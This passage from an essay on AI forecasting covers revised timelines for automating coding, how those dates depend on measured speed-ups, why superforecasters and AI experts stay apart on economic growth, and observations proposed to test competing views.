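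In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect that milestone in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Ege Erdil's forecast is far less aggressive, with a 20% chance of a similar level of ability before 2029.

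The group's simplest method shows how much such dates depend on their inputs. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times. He assumed that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points.

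| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | lower result in METR's second trial | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | higher result in METR's second trial | spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its own staff | autumn 2027 |

Measured productivity barely mattered in the worked example, but it changes this date by two and a half years because this method assumes continued exponential growth and uses the speed-up only to find the starting point. The speed-up is quite important for estimating when superhuman general intelligence would arrive if AI progress doesn't level off, though it is weak evidence about whether progress will level off.

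METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change in November. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

When an observation is that surprising, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should raise that to 25% after the report, and someone who began at 15% should end at 59%. Lifland and colleagues accepted the report more or less at face value, which requires concluding that the old model was badly overconfident. They looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion.

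They checked the date against several other extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027, with one at mid-2028. These extrapolations use Anthropic's automation levels, its staff's self-reports and the recent rise in capability scores. Much of this data comes from the same company over the same months, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between unrelated sources.

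### Why the two camps stay apart

Forecasts might converge if everyone applied the same rule to the same evidence. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts to make them converge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 5% and the median AI expert 25%.

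The participants then read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours over two months summarising each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

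According to the article, this is because the arguments are weak and people start from very different beliefs. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. An economist, for example, has seen many celebrated technologies leave the growth rate unchanged. Economic models don't settle the matter, because the same model can produce explosive or ordinary growth depending on its assumptions. On a smaller scale, different inputs to one formula gave a tenfold difference in the MIT Stone Center's comparison.

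A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so moving a typical superforecaster to the typical expert's view would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.3. If both instead saw evidence with a ratio of 3, and agreed on that ratio, the superforecaster would move from 5% to 14% and the expert from 25% to 50%. The gap between them would grow from 20 to 36 percentage points. With a ratio of 100, they would reach 84% and 97%, and the gap would be 13 points.

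This explains well why arguments failed to persuade people in 2022, but events may still persuade them. A solved Millennium Prize problem is much stronger evidence about AI's abilities than an essay predicting that AI will solve one. The tournament question was also about economic growth, where events have so far been less dramatic. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful. It traces the spread in growth forecasts, from an extra 0.1% to an extra 30% a year, to three assumptions, each of which implies predictions that people can already test.

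### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a threshold that would change their mind. Believers in superintelligence could do the same. The thresholds below are suggestions, based on trends where they exist.

| Observation | Would favour A | Would favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts about research proposals, on a larger test like TASTE, by the end of 2027 | 77%, the estimated human rate | below 60% |
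| First score on a new kind of test, before companies can practise for it | at least half the human score | below 5%, rising only after practice |
| OpenAI's agents on delegated tasks of four to eight hours, without help, in October 2027 | at least 60% success | below 45% |
| METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2027 | above 145 hours | below 80 hours |
| Twenty six-month software projects, chosen in advance and given to agents alone, by the end of 2028 | at least 10 finished | 2 or fewer finished |
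| American output per person, by the end of 2033 | a rise of 15% in one year above the previous peak | see below |

The third row extends the growth in OpenAI's figures between March and October 2026, which would raise the success rate from 35% to about 60% in a year. In the fourth row, METR's old seven-month doubling time would give a horizon of 145 hours, while 80 hours would mean that the horizon had not doubled in 13 months. These thresholds refer to specific tasks, so they mostly avoid the problem that capability scales lack equal units.

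The fifth row is there because time horizons may stop being a useful measure beyond a few weeks. Cotra points out that hardly any task is a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long. People split big projects into pieces. If agents could do this too, completing 80-hour tasks reliably might be enough for projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take a person two months.

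The first two rows should move a forecast most, because they test whether ability extends beyond what companies can easily score. If models have a 40% chance of reaching 77% on the judgment test under A and a 5% chance under B, reaching that score would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the worked example's 75% to 96%. Falling short would have a ratio of 0.63 and lower the 75% to 65%. Continued growth in time horizons would move the forecast less, since a technology that levels off in 2032 would still be growing in 2027.

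The last row is even more lopsided. It comes from a public wager that the economist Arnold Kling read as four to one against such growth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*. The bet counts growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession can't win it. If such growth had a 10% chance under A and a 0.1% chance under B, seeing it would multiply the odds of A by 100. Not seeing it would multiply them by 0.9, so seven more years of ordinary growth would lower the 75% only to about 73%.
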